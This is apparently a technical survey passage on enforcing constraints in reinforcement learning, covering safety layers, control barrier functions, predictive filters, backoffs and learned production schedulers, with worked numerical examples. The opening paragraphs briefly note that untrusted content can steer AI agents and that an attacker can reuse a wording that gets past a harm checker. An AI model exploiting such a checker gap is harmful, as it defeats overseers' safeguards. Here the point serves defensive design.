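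*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists fallible judgements of this kind as one way agents differ from the programs that classical theory covers. Agents also handle data of unlimited size, have irreversible effects, and read untrusted content that can steer what they propose. The paper therefore uses "certified" narrowly, to mean either that a guardrail enforces a rule, assuming the judgements are fixed and correct, or that it limits the average risk under stated statistical assumptions.

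A checker's average miss rate can understate the risk when someone is trying to get past it. Suppose the average is 5% of harmful actions. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it, and the miss rate for that wording may be close to 100%.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, describes several layers of protection around such checks, including narrow permissions, spending caps, trial runs in a sandbox and human approval for irreversible actions. It warns that human approval takes time and money, and that strict rules also block some harmless actions. A spending cap, however, can be enforced without interpreting any text. If the payment system enforces a $100 cap that the agent can't alter or bypass, the agent can't spend more than that, even if every other check fails.

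## How are constraints enforced on continuous actions?

Continuous actions, such as a heating rate or a production quantity, can take infinitely many values, so a shield cannot check them one by one as it can for a valve that is either open or closed. Engineers usually add a safety filter instead, which changes the proposed action only as much as needed to meet the constraints.

### The nearest permitted action

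Suppose a policy proposes making 6 tonnes of one product and 5 tonnes of another. Material use is the first quantity plus twice the second, and the limit is 12. The proposal needs 16. Action projection replaces it with the nearest action within the limit:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-a^{\pi}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_1+2a_2\le 12,$$

where $a^{\pi}$ is the policy's proposal. The shortest way to the limit runs along the constraint's coefficients, (1, 2). Moving back by (1, 2) saves 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 units of material, and the factory has to save 4, so it moves back by 0.8 of that amount. The result is (6, 5) − 0.8 × (1, 2) = (5.2, 3.4), which uses exactly 12 units. A proposal already within the limit stays as it is.

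The nearest action may not be the best. If the products earn $10 and $30 per tonne, (5.2, 3.4) earns $154, while (2, 5) earns $170 from the same amount of material. The nearest action also depends on the units. If the factory measured the first product in hundreds of kilograms and the second in tonnes, a change in the first would count as ten times as large, and the projection would give about 5.99 and 3.005 tonnes. The designer therefore has to choose a distance that reflects how much each change matters.

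### Learning how an action changes the constraint

Projection requires a formula for the effect of an action. Material use has one, but the effect of a fan setting on the temperature of a data centre may not. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn this effect from records of past actions. If $c(s)$ is a measured quantity such as temperature, their model predicts its value in the next state $s'$ as

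$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a.$$

A small neural network calculates the coefficients $g(s)$ from the current state. The prediction is linear in the action, so if $C$ is the limit, the projection has a simple solution:

$$a^*=a^{\pi}-\lambda g,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top a^{\pi}+c(s)-C}{g^\top g}\right).$$

In the factory, $g$ is (1, 2), $c(s)$ is 0 and $C$ is 12, which gives λ = 0.8 again. Dalal and colleagues add this calculation to the policy network as a final "safety layer".

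The formula assumes that at most one constraint affects the answer. If the policy proposes (1, 9), the formula returns (−0.4, 6.2), in which the first production quantity is negative. The nearest action that also satisfies the lower limit of zero is (0, 6). Finding it requires a method that handles both constraints together, such as a quadratic programming solver.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks. In two, the agent had to move a ball towards a changing target while keeping it inside an interval or a cube. In the other two, it had to steer a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. With the safety layer, they counted no violations in any of the 10 training runs per task. Without it, many episodes ended in a violation, even when the agent received a penalty for coming close to a boundary. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, and no width was best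 in every task. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

These tasks suit the method because a violation ended the episode, so agents without the layer seldom got far enough to earn a reward. The layer also started correcting before the object reached the boundary. In the spaceship corridor, it kept a margin of 5% of the corridor's width from each wall, because a moving ship cannot stop immediately. The violation count excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that supplied the training data, and those episodes ended whenever the object crossed a boundary.

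Training the safety layer's model on episodes that repeated one random action gave more accurate predictions than training it on episodes with a new random action at each step, but the resulting layer performed worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the safety-layer method fails in tasks with complex cost functions.

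### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the hand-picked margin with a limit on how quickly a system may approach the boundary. The designer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. If the state changes at the rate $\dot s=m(s)+b(s)\,a$, the action must satisfy

$$\nabla h(s)^\top\bigl(m(s)+b(s)\,a\bigr)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(s),$$

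where α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly, near it only slowly, and at the boundary not at all. If the inequality always holds, $h$ at time $t$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never becomes negative. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if an action that satisfies the inequality exists in every safe state.

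Suppose a furnace must stay below 900 °C, so $h$ is 900 minus its temperature. With α at 0.1 per minute, the furnace may warm by up to 10 degrees per minute at 800 °C, but only by 2 at 880 °C. If it loses 5 degrees per minute to its surroundings at 880 °C, the burner may add at most 7 degrees per minute, so a policy action that would add 12 is reduced to 7.

With several actions, the filter solves a quadratic program at every step:

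$$\min_a\ \lVert a-a^{\pi}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(s)^\top\bigl(m(s)+b(s)\,a\bigr)\ge-\alpha h(s).$$

This is the same projection as before, with the barrier inequality in place of the material limit. The inequality is linear in the action even if $h$ and the dynamics are complicated functions of the state, so the program is quick to solve. A computer acts at intervals, so it needs a discrete-time version of the inequality. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* requires $h$ after a step of length Δt to be at least (1 − αΔt) times its previous value. If the furnace controller acts once a minute, $h$ may fall by at most 10% per step.

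The hard part is finding $h$. For a truck, the distance to an obstacle is not enough, because the pedals control acceleration and have no immediate effect on the rate at which the distance changes. The function also has to include speed. Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, use a safety index whose simplest form is

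$$\phi=d_{\min}-d-k\,\dot d,$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\dot d$ its rate of change. The index must stay at or below zero, so its sign is the opposite of that of $h$. With a minimum distance of 1 metre and $k$ at 2 seconds, a truck 4 metres from an obstacle has an index of −1 if it approaches at 1 metre per second. At 2 metres per second the index is +1, and the truck has to brake.

No general method avoids heavy computation for more complicated systems. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that constructing a barrier function can take time exponential in the number of state variables. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which can calculate a safe set directly, becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables.

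### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids calculating a large safe set in advance. It accepts an action if, after that action, a backup plan still exists that leads to a small set of states known to be safe. Krasowski and colleagues describe the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger, which solves

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}}\ \lVert a_0-a^{\pi}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad & s_{l+1}=f(s_l,a_l),\\ & s_l \text{ is safe for } l=1,\dots,L-1,\\ & s_L\in\mathbb{M}.\end{aligned}$$

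Here $f$ is a model of the dynamics, $L$ is the number of steps in the plan, and $\mathbb{M}$ is a set that a known controller can keep the system in forever. The filter executes only $a_0$ and then solves the problem again from the next state.

Suppose a warehouse truck travels at 6 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by up to 2 metres per second squared. $\mathbb{M}$ contains the states in which the truck stands still in front of the wall. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for the next second, the truck will cover 7 metres and then need another 16 to stop. A filter that checked only the next second would accept this, because the truck would still be 13 metres from the wall. The predictive filter reduces the acceleration to about 1.3 metres per second squared, so that the truck can just stop in time.

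The plan must be long enough to reach $\mathbb{M}$. At 6 metres per second the truck needs three seconds to stop, so a filter that planned only two seconds ahead would find no acceptable plan, even on an empty track. The filter must also solve an optimisation problem over the whole plan at every step. Krasowski and colleagues note that for fast systems, versions of the filter that allow for disturbances often work only with linear models.

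Moving obstacles add further difficulty, because a truck that has stopped safely can still be hit by another. Designers often settle for the weaker requirement that the truck never cause a collision, though other vehicles may. Krasowski and colleagues call this legal or passive safety.

### When no permitted action exists

A projection has no solution if the constraints contradict each other. For example, if the factory must deliver at least 8 tonnes of the first product and 3 of the second, it needs 14 units of material but has only 12. A barrier filter has the same problem if the furnace would have to cool faster than it can.

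If the solver finds no new plan, the predictive filter continues with the previous one, whose remaining steps still lead to $\mathbb{M}$ if the model is correct. Other filters can switch to a fail-safe controller, which someone has to design beforehand. Neither fallback helps if the system starts in a state from which no safe plan exists.

Small rounding errors can also leave a projection problem without a solution, as Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments. They also observed that projection tends to move the system to the edge of its safe set, where fewer safe actions are available at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, very few may remain. They suggest projecting to a point inside the boundary, at a distance that the program could learn.

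### What projection does to learning

When the policy proposes (6, 5), the factory makes (5.2, 3.4). It makes the same quantities if the policy proposes (7, 7) or (16, 25), because all these proposals lie on one line in the direction (1, 2). The derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is

$$I-\frac{gg^\top}{g^\top g}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.4\\-0.4&0.2\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying this matrix by (1, 2) gives zero. The reward therefore contains no information about how far the proposal exceeds the limit. If there is only one action, as in the furnace, the gradient vanishes completely, since every proposal above 7 has the same result. Differentiating through the solver, as planners do when they train forecasts, gives the correct derivative, but the correct derivative is zero in this direction.

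The gradient can also be wrong. Some algorithms train a network to predict the reward of an action, then change the policy in the direction that raises the prediction. If the training data contain only executed actions, they include nothing like (16, 25). The network's predictions for such actions are therefore unreliable, and following them could push the proposals even further from the limit.

As with a shield, when an action is corrected, the designer must choose whether the program records the action the policy proposed or the one that was executed, along with the reward the executed action earned. Recording the executed action is more accurate, but algorithms like PPO are designed to learn from actions chosen by the current policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording the executed action only for algorithms that can learn from other policies' actions.

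Adding a penalty for each correction is often a better solution. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the correction, it restores the missing signal. The correction is about 1.8 long for (6, 5) and 24 long for (16, 25), so the penalty pushes the proposals back towards the limit. Krasowski and colleagues found that even a constant penalty improved results, though they warn that other tasks may need careful tuning. Projection does not always need a remedy. In Dalal and colleagues' videos of the spaceship task, the policy gradually learns the layer's evasive manoeuvres, so the layer intervenes less often.

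### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared projection, masking and replacement, which swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or a fail-safe controller's action. They tested the methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to hover at a fixed point. For each task, they calculated one set of safe states, allowing for bounded disturbances, and used it for all three methods. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone.

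None of the protected agents violated a constraint. The table shows results for three of the algorithms on the drone after training, averaged over 30 episodes. TD3 handles continuous actions and learns from stored experience. The first number is the reward (closer to zero is better), and the percentage is the share of actions that the filter changed. Replacement here means substituting a random safe action.

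| Method | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Projection | −0.31; 47% | −0.34; 46% | −0.25; 26% |
| Projection with penalty | −0.33; 44% | −0.24; 2% | −0.22; 26% |
| Replacement | −0.39; 23% | −0.13; 2% | −0.19; 12% |
| Replacement with penalty | −0.28; 10% | −0.11; 0% | −0.21; 13% |

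The unprotected agents with continuous actions had violation rates of about 95% and earned little reward. With discrete actions, unprotected PPO had no violations in these final episodes and did as well as the best protected agent.

How the program recorded corrected actions mattered as much as the method. When PPO with continuous actions was trained on random replacements recorded as its own actions, the filter still had to change 86% of its actions after training. When PPO was trained on its original proposals with a penalty, the filter had to change 10%.

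Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. Replacement's advantage is not very consistent, however. Projection did better than replacement for PPO with continuous actions when neither used a penalty, and masking was the best method for TD3. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was often about 0.1. Masking may have been at a disadvantage because no masking method for continuous actions existed, so Krasowski and colleagues used a simple one of their own. It shrinks the range of actions to a box around the same centre, which excludes many safe actions.

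Both tasks also reward the agent for staying near the middle of the safe set, so choosing a random safe action loses little reward and projecting to the edge is a disadvantage. In the factory, the most profitable plan often uses all the material, so a random permitted plan could be much worse than the nearest one. The results may therefore not carry over to production.

### What a barrier proof covers

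*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* applies barrier functions to programs that generate images or robot movements. These programs start with random noise and turn it into a finished sample in many small steps. The noise almost always violates the constraint, so the method starts with a looser one and tightens it gradually. It replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde h(x,t)=h(x)+\varepsilon(t),$$

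where ε starts large enough to make $\tilde h$ positive and reaches zero at the last step. If the noise has $h=-5$, ε could fall from 5 to 0 in a straight line, so that halfway through, the sample may still have an $h$ of −2.5. At every step, a quadratic program finds the smallest correction that meets the barrier condition. Early corrections are preferable because they distort the model's output less. In the paper's bound on this distortion, a correction counts 100 times as much when the noise is ten times weaker.

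$\tilde h$ starts nonnegative, and each step preserves at least a fixed, nonnegative share of it, so it is still nonnegative at the end. By then ε is zero, so the finished sample satisfies $h\ge 0$. This proof works for safe sets of any shape and for any generator of this kind. All samples in the paper's experiments satisfied their constraints.

However, the theorem assumes that every step meets the exact barrier condition, while the implemented program uses a linear approximation. Suppose $h(x)=1-x^2$ and $x$ is 0.9. After a step of 0.105, the approximation predicts an $h$ of 0.001, which is just safe, but the true value is −0.010. The error shrinks with the step size, but the paper leaves a bound on the total error to future work.

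The guarantee is also exact only if $h$ applies directly to what the generator produces. Many image generators produce a compressed code and then convert it into an image. If the constraint concerns the image, the guarantee holds only up to the error of this conversion.

Even an exact guarantee covers only $h$ as the designer wrote it. If $h$ is the distance between a robot's hand and a person, the proof does not cover the robot's elbow or a long pipe in its hand.

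The proof also relies on the generator drawing its random noise before it calculates the correction, which lets it cancel the noise exactly. The controller of a physical system can't do this, because it has to act before the disturbance occurs. For example, a furnace controller has to choose the burner setting before a draught cools the furnace or a worker closes the door.

### Uncertain models and probabilistic filters

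Like a shield, a filter can assume the worst case if a disturbance has a known limit. Suppose the furnace normally loses 5 degrees per minute at 880 °C but could lose anywhere from 4 to 6. The filter must then assume a loss of 4 and limit the burner to 6 degrees per minute instead of 7.

When nobody knows such a range, the program can estimate it from data. Zhao and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and also gives the uncertainty σ of its prediction. The filter then applies the safety index to a pessimistic estimate:

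$$\phi(\mu)+L\beta\sigma<\max(\phi(s)-\eta,\ 0).$$

Here μ is the predicted next state, $L$ limits how quickly the index can change with the state, β sets the confidence level, and η is the minimum improvement required in a state with a high index. In a safe state with an index below η, the right side is zero. With an uncertainty allowance of 2, a predicted index of −3 then passes and a predicted index of −1 fails. The allowance is larger where the program has little data, so the filter is stricter there.

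Zhao and colleagues also address infeasibility by showing how to choose the data and the index so that, with probability 1 − δ, every state has an action that passes the test. This requires a sample transition from each point of a sufficiently fine grid of states. With six state variables and 20 values for each, the grid would have 64 million points. The theory also assumes that the true dynamics are deterministic and measurements are noiseless. Zhao and colleagues report almost no violations in simulations.

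Chen and colleagues drop the model of the dynamics and work with Ψ, the probability that the system stays safe over a future period. If this probability should be at least 1 − α, where α is now the permitted risk, their condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s')]-\Psi(s)\ \ge\ -F\bigl(\Psi(s)-(1-\alpha)\bigr),$$

where $F$ is a concave function with $F(q)\le q$. This is like a barrier inequality for a probability. Suppose the target is 95% and $F(q)=q$. From a state with a 99% chance of staying safe, the agent may take an action that lowers the chance by 4 percentage points. From a state with 90%, it must choose an action that raises the chance by at least 5 on average.

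In practice, neural networks estimate the expected future cost and how each action changes it. A policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier proposes an action, and a numerical search adjusts it until the estimates meet the safety condition. This adjustment can let an unsafe action through if the networks are wrong, which is most likely early in training. Chen and colleagues report almost no violations during training in simulation and about 24% more reward than competing methods. On real robots picking or reaching for fruit, their method reduced violations by 65%.

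## Can reinforcement learning plan production without breaking plant limits?

Production planners already have solvers whose plans satisfy every constraint in the optimization model. A learned policy is therefore worth using only if it respects the plant's limits and either produces plans faster or handles unexpected events better.

### Why planners try learned policies

In *An Industrial Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Production Scheduling*, Hubbs, Wassick and colleagues explain why chemical planners often give up on optimisation models. Rush orders and breakdowns force planners to change the model's schedule, and after a month, the schedule the plant followed hardly resembles the original. The ERCIM News article *Reinforcement learning for short term production scheduling with sequence dependent setup waste* describes similar problems in foil extrusion, where a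 broken machine or a missing material can require a new plan at short notice.

The planner could solve the program again after every surprise, but a large mixed-integer program can take too long to solve that often. Accounting for uncertainty makes the program even larger. If demand can take three values each day, there are 59,049 possible demand histories over ten days.

Most of the computation for a learned policy happens during training. The policy is trained in a simulator, which can include any probability distribution or nonlinear process that a programmer can code. After training, each decision takes one pass through a neural network, usually in milliseconds or less. The policy can still choose an action when a batch is late, because it responds to the current state of the plant instead of following a fixed plan.

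A learned policy's speed advantage shrinks as solvers improve. Adelgren, Samadi and Maravelias present several techniques for solving scheduling programs faster in *Recent Advances in Discrete Time Chemical Production Scheduling MILP Models*. A plant that makes one decision an hour also gains little from an answer in a millisecond if the solver needs only a minute.

### Choosing from a list of permitted tasks

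Hubbs, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A deep reinforcement learning approach for chemical production scheduling*, compared a learned policy with several mixed-integer programs for scheduling a continuous reactor. They used an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates the reward that will follow. Switching products was costly, but the problem had no setup times or rules about which task could follow which. Mowbray, Zhang and Del Rio Chanona (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling of Chemical Production Processes*, call the method appealing but the case relatively simple, and include rules about task order in their own study.

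The simulated plant has four parallel units and either 8 or 15 customer orders. Each unit can process only some of the orders, and some orders cannot follow others. Units need cleaning between orders, and the cleaning time depends on the sequence of orders. The aim is to finish all orders early and minimize late deliveries.

If orders $i$ and $m$ use the same unit, one has to end before the other starts:

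$$T_i^{\text{start}}\ge T_m^{\text{end}}\quad\text{or}\quad T_m^{\text{start}}\ge T_i^{\text{end}}.$$

A mixed-integer program plans the whole sequence at once, so it needs on/off variables to choose between alternatives. It has 304 of these variables for 8 orders and 990 for 15. A policy that chooses only the next task does not need them. A short piece of code lists the orders each free unit may take next, and the policy chooses from this list, which is a form of action masking. The policy network outputs one number per unit, and the code rounds it to a permitted order.

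Because of the rounding, a small change in the network often has no effect, while a slightly larger one can change the whole schedule. Gradients are therefore of little use, so Mowbray, Zhang and Del Rio Chanona search for good network weights directly. They test 60 candidate networks in 50 simulated runs each, adjust the candidates, and repeat this 150 times, for a total of 450,000 simulations.

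The rule that two units must not start the same order at the same moment does not fit the list, because whether unit 2 may start order 5 depends on what unit 1 is about to start. Letting unit 1 always choose first would solve this but would bias the policy, so breaking the rule is only penalised. This rule held in most simulated runs, but not all, while the rules on the list hold in every run if the code is correct.

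The table compares the policy with a solver that plans using expected processing times and due dates, and re-solves its program as the plant's state changes. The numbers are average costs, so lower is better. In the cases with release times, some units or orders are not available at the start.

| Uncertain quantities | Release times | 8 orders: policy | 8 orders: solver | 15 orders: policy | 15 orders: solver |
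|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 62.0 | 62.0 | 107.0 | 107.0 |
| None | yes | 65.0 | 65.0 | 143.0 | 137.0 |
| Due dates | no | 61.9 | 63.3 | 113.3 | 108.4 |
| Due dates | yes | 66.0 | 66.3 | 150.5 | 142.7 |
| Processing times | no | 66.8 | 70.1 | 119.4 | 123.4 |
| Processing times | yes | 73.8 | 73.6 | 167.1 | 166.6 |
| Both | no | 67.4 | 71.6 | 127.2 | 125.9 |
| Both | yes | 75.3 | 75.1 | 171.6 | 167.5 |

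The solver won 8 of the 16 comparisons, the policy won 5, and 3 were ties. With 8 orders the policy did slightly better overall, but with 15 orders the policy won only once. This somewhat weakens the case for learned policies, since planners most need an alternative to the solver on large problems. The solver also treated expected values as certain. A program that included the uncertainty might have done better, though Mowbray, Zhang and Del Rio Chanona argue that such programs are practically unsolvable at industrial size without large approximations.

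The solver also had the better safety record, with no violations reported. For the policy with 15 orders, a cautious estimate of the probability of meeting all constraints fell as low as 95%. Testing each candidate in more than 50 simulated runs would probably help, but make training longer.

With 8 orders, the policy needed 150 times less computation per decision than the solver, and with 15 orders, 500 times less. Training took one to two hours. If the solver took 10 seconds per decision, two hours of training would take as long as 720 solver decisions, or a month of hourly scheduling. Training is worthwhile if the policy lasts for a year, but not if a new set of orders or a new machine requires retraining every week.

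### Training for the worst outcomes

The method is "distributional" in that the search can minimise the average cost over the worst 20% of runs, a CVaR objective, instead of the average over all runs. Each candidate already has 50 simulated runs, so the program only has to average the worst 10.

In five of six tests with 8 orders, the resulting policy did better than the solver in the worst 20% of runs. The average improvement over all six was 2.3%, but Mowbray, Zhang and Del Rio Chanona advise caution because of sampling error. The advantage over their own ordinary policies, which were trained for average performance, is less clear. In two of the six tests, the ordinary policy also did slightly better in the worst 20% of runs than the policy trained for those runs, though ten runs are not many for estimating the tail of a distribution.

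A CVaR objective lowers the average cost of very bad schedules, but it does not limit the probability of breaking a rule. Three of the six policies trained this way broke the penalised rule in about one of 500 test runs.

Errors in the simulator had a much larger effect. Mowbray, Zhang and Del Rio Chanona took a policy trained for 8 orders and tested it in plants whose processing times differed from those in training. The cautious estimate of constraint satisfaction fell from 99% to 95% when the bounds on these times were wrong by one time step, and to about 80% when they were wrong by two. The policy presumably broke the penalised rule, because the list of permitted tasks depends on the plant's actual state and stays correct even if the simulator was wrong.

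### A learned scheduler in a working plant

By 2020, a learned policy was producing daily schedules for a reactor at the chemical company Dow. Hubbs, Wassick and colleagues describe the plant as a continuous reactor that makes six products, followed by a packaging line that packs each product in two ways. The reactor has minimum run lengths, limited capacity and limited raw materials. Switching between products wastes material, and some switches are forbidden. The schedule for the next seven days is fixed, because customers, shippers and staff rely on it.

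The policy chooses only the packaging sequence. A separate calculation works backwards to find a reactor schedule that supplies the packaging line. Hubbs, Wassick and colleagues trained the policy with PPO in a simulator built from the plant's records. No single decision had an obvious reward, so they trained 48 agents with different weights on the parts of the reward. The next round started from the agents that earned the most profit over a whole episode.

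In a test on historical demand, the policy could fill customer orders on request 99% of the time, compared with 85% for the human planners over the same periods. The planners' figure comes from the real plant and the policy's from a simulation, which probably left out some of the problems the planners faced. The test did not include a solver.

In the live system, planners review each schedule before the plant follows it. Performance dropped twice over the first months, first after a long unplanned outage and again from around day 90, when a new upstream computer system introduced data errors and counted some orders twice. Hubbs, Wassick and colleagues found that many of the plant's states differed from those in training, and they suggest calling in a person when the difference becomes too large.

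They do not report how often the policy proposed a schedule that broke a plant limit, so it is hard to tell how much protection the policy, the backward calculation and the planners each contributed.

### Backing off from a limit

A list of permitted tasks works when the program can check a rule before acting. But in many chemical processes, the limits apply to concentrations that depend on the action indirectly and with some randomness. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues handle such limits by training the policy against stricter ones (*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, 2020).

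A backoff is the distance between the true limit and the stricter one. Suppose nitrate in a tank must stay below 800 mg per litre. In simulations of the current policy, the nitrate level at a certain time is normally distributed with a mean of 780 and a standard deviation of 20, so it exceeds the limit in 16% of runs. The 99th percentile is about 827, which is 47 above the mean. If the policy keeps the mean at 753 and the spread stays the same, the level exceeds 800 in 1% of runs.

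Petsagkourakis and colleagues want a limit on the probability of any violation in the whole run. They write constraint $j$ at time $t$ as $g_{j,t}\le 0$ and proceed as follows:

1. Train a policy without backoffs and simulate it many times.
2. For each constraint and time, set an initial backoff $b^0_{j,t}$ equal to the distance from the mean of $g_{j,t}$ to a high percentile, as in the nitrate example.
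3. Multiply the initial backoffs for each constraint by a factor $\gamma_j$.
4. Train the policy again with a penalty for crossing the stricter limits.
5. Simulate the new policy 1,000 times and count the runs with any violation.
6. Choose new factors and return to step 3, until the share of safe runs is close to the target.

In step 4, the policy maximises the expected value of

$$J-\kappa\sum_t\bigl\lVert\max(0,\ g_t+b_t)\bigr\rVert_p^p,\qquad b_{j,t}=\gamma_j\,b^0_{j,t},$$

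where $J$ is the reward, κ is the weight of the penalty and $p$ is 1 or 2. This is an ordinary fixed penalty, which doesn't guarantee any particular number of violations. The method gets around this by testing the trained policy and moving the limit, so κ affects how well training works but not whether the test in step 5 is valid.

The factors are needed because the initial backoffs treat each constraint and each time separately, but the joint risk also depends on how often violations occur together. Backoffs that are larger than necessary reduce output, and very large ones may leave no acceptable policy.

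### Testing the joint risk by simulation

A run counts as safe only if it meets every constraint at every time. If $k$ out of $S$ simulated runs are unsafe, the true probability of a safe run is at least $q$ with confidence $1-\epsilon$, where $q$ solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{S}{i}(1-q)^i q^{S-i}=\epsilon.$$

With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, this lower bound is 99.5% if no run is unsafe, 99.2% if two are, and just below 99% if three are. A policy can therefore have at most two unsafe runs in 1,000 if the user wants the bound to be at least 99%.

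Each new set of factors requires another round of training, so trying thousands of sets would take far too long. Petsagkourakis and colleagues instead use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts how far each set would be from the target and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tries a set with a good or highly uncertain prediction. Their examples needed no more than 13 rounds, each starting from the previous policy.

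The simulated system was a tank of cyanobacteria that produce phycocyanin, a blue pigment for food and cosmetics. The policy controlled the light and the inflow of nitrate, and had to keep the nitrate level below 800 and the ratio of pigment to biomass below a set value. In the first case, the simulator used known equations with uncertain parameters, and in the second, a Gaussian process fitted to data from only eight runs.

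| Simulator | Target for safe runs | Safe runs without backoffs | Safe runs with backoffs | Loss of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 2.4% |
| Learned from data | 95% | 24% | 97% | 10.5% |

The policy meets the limits on light and inflow exactly, because the network's last step maps its output into the permitted range. The limits on nitrate and pigment hold only statistically, and only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. As with PPO-Lag, nothing corrects the network's actions after training.

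The statistical guarantee has a weakness even in a perfect simulator, because the confidence bound applies to one policy tested once, whereas the search tests many and keeps one that passes. If 13 unsafe policies each had a 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 13%. Running another 1,000 simulations of the final policy would solve this with little extra computation.

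The other weakness is that the search can stop before the lower bound reaches its target. It minimises the squared difference between the two and may stop once this is at most 0.0001, so with a target of 99% it could accept a lower bound of 98%. This did not happen in the first case, where all 1,000 runs were safe, but a user should check the bound itself.

### When the simulator is also a guess

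Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, point out that researchers often test a policy on the same model they trained it on. Such a test cannot reveal errors in the model. They instead fit a Gaussian process to 32 batches, train a policy on it with PPO, and test the policy on the equations that produced the batches. These equations stand in for the real process, so the test is still a simulation.

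The process grows microalgae that produce lutein over six days, with one decision a day about light and nitrate inflow. It has three limits, on biomass, nitrate and the ratio of lutein to biomass. The permitted joint risk is 0.1%. The method splits it equally among the three limits with Boole's inequality, so each gets a risk ι of about 0.033%. The backoff then comes from Cantelli's inequality:

$$b_{j,t}=\xi_j\sqrt{\frac{1-\iota}{\iota}}\ \sigma_{j,t}.$$

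Here $\sigma_{j,t}$ is the Gaussian process's standard deviation for constraint $j$ at time $t$, and $\xi_j$ is a factor between 0 and 1. Unlike the method of Petsagkourakis and colleagues, this approach needs no simulations to set the initial backoffs.

With $\xi_j=1$, the backoff would be about 55 standard deviations, where a normal distribution would need only 3.4. Hardly any process could run that far from its limits. Bayesian optimisation therefore reduces the factors, but any factor below 1 loses the guarantee of Cantelli's inequality, so in practice the policy's safety depends on the simulations that test it. The formula also allows the full 0.033% risk on each of the six days, so even the full backoff would only keep the joint risk below about 0.6%.

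The reward includes a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty to keep the policy away from states where the model is unreliable, because a policy trained on an imperfect model tends to exploit the model's errors. For instance, a model fitted to 32 batches could predict an unrealistically high yield under bright light because none of the batches used bright light.

The search for the factors scores each policy by

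$$\bigl(J-0.1\,\sigma_J\bigr)\,e^{-U},\qquad U=\bigl(F-0.999\bigr)^2,$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $\sigma_J$ its standard deviation and $F$ the lower bound on the share of safe runs. This rule is surprisingly tolerant. If $F$ falls from 99.9% to 90%, the score falls by only 1%, so a policy with a hundred times the permitted risk would win if it earned a little over 1% more. The steep penalties during training probably prevented such a result here.

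The table shows results from 500 simulated runs per method on the stand-in for the real process. Dynamic optimisation calculates all six days' actions in advance, while nonlinear model predictive control solves the problem again each day from the current state. The row for dynamic optimisation gives the range over four starting points.

| Method | Safe runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 100% | 15.2 |
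| Dynamic optimisation | 5–7% | 16.6–16.7 |
| Nonlinear model predictive control | 15% | 11.6 |

The fixed plan earned about 9% more reward than the policy but broke a limit in more than nine out of ten runs. Predictive control also planned right up to the limits. When random variation took the process over one of them, the solver often found no permitted action and instead returned a plan that reduced the violation.

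The comparison is less favourable to learning than it looks. Both solvers had the correct equations but did not account for uncertainty or keep a safety margin, so they were bound to break limits often. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test stochastic predictive control, which plans with a margin, and only expect their method to be competitive with it. They also leave open whether the advantage comes from reinforcement learning or from the Gaussian process's description of uncertainty.

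The 500 safe runs cannot confirm the target either, because they show with 95% confidence only that the risk is below 0.6%, six times the permitted 0.1%. Confirming it directly would take about 3,000 runs without a violation, which is easy in a simulator but would take nearly 50 years in a single tank.

### Leaving the last step to a solver

A policy can also keep a solver for the final choice of action. Suppose a warehouse supplies two shops, and a critic network has learned to estimate the long-term profit $Q(s,a)$ of shipping quantities $a_1$ and $a_2$ when the warehouse and shops are in state $s$. Instead of asking a second network for the quantities, the program solves

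$$\max_{a\ge 0}\ Q(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_1+a_2\le\text{stock}.$$

The critic may be a large network, but a solver can still handle it if its units have the common form $y=\max(0,u)$, where $u$ is a linear function of the unit's inputs. The big-M device describes such a unit exactly:

$$y\ge u,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le u+M(1-z),\qquad y\le Mz,\qquad z\in\{0,1\}.$$

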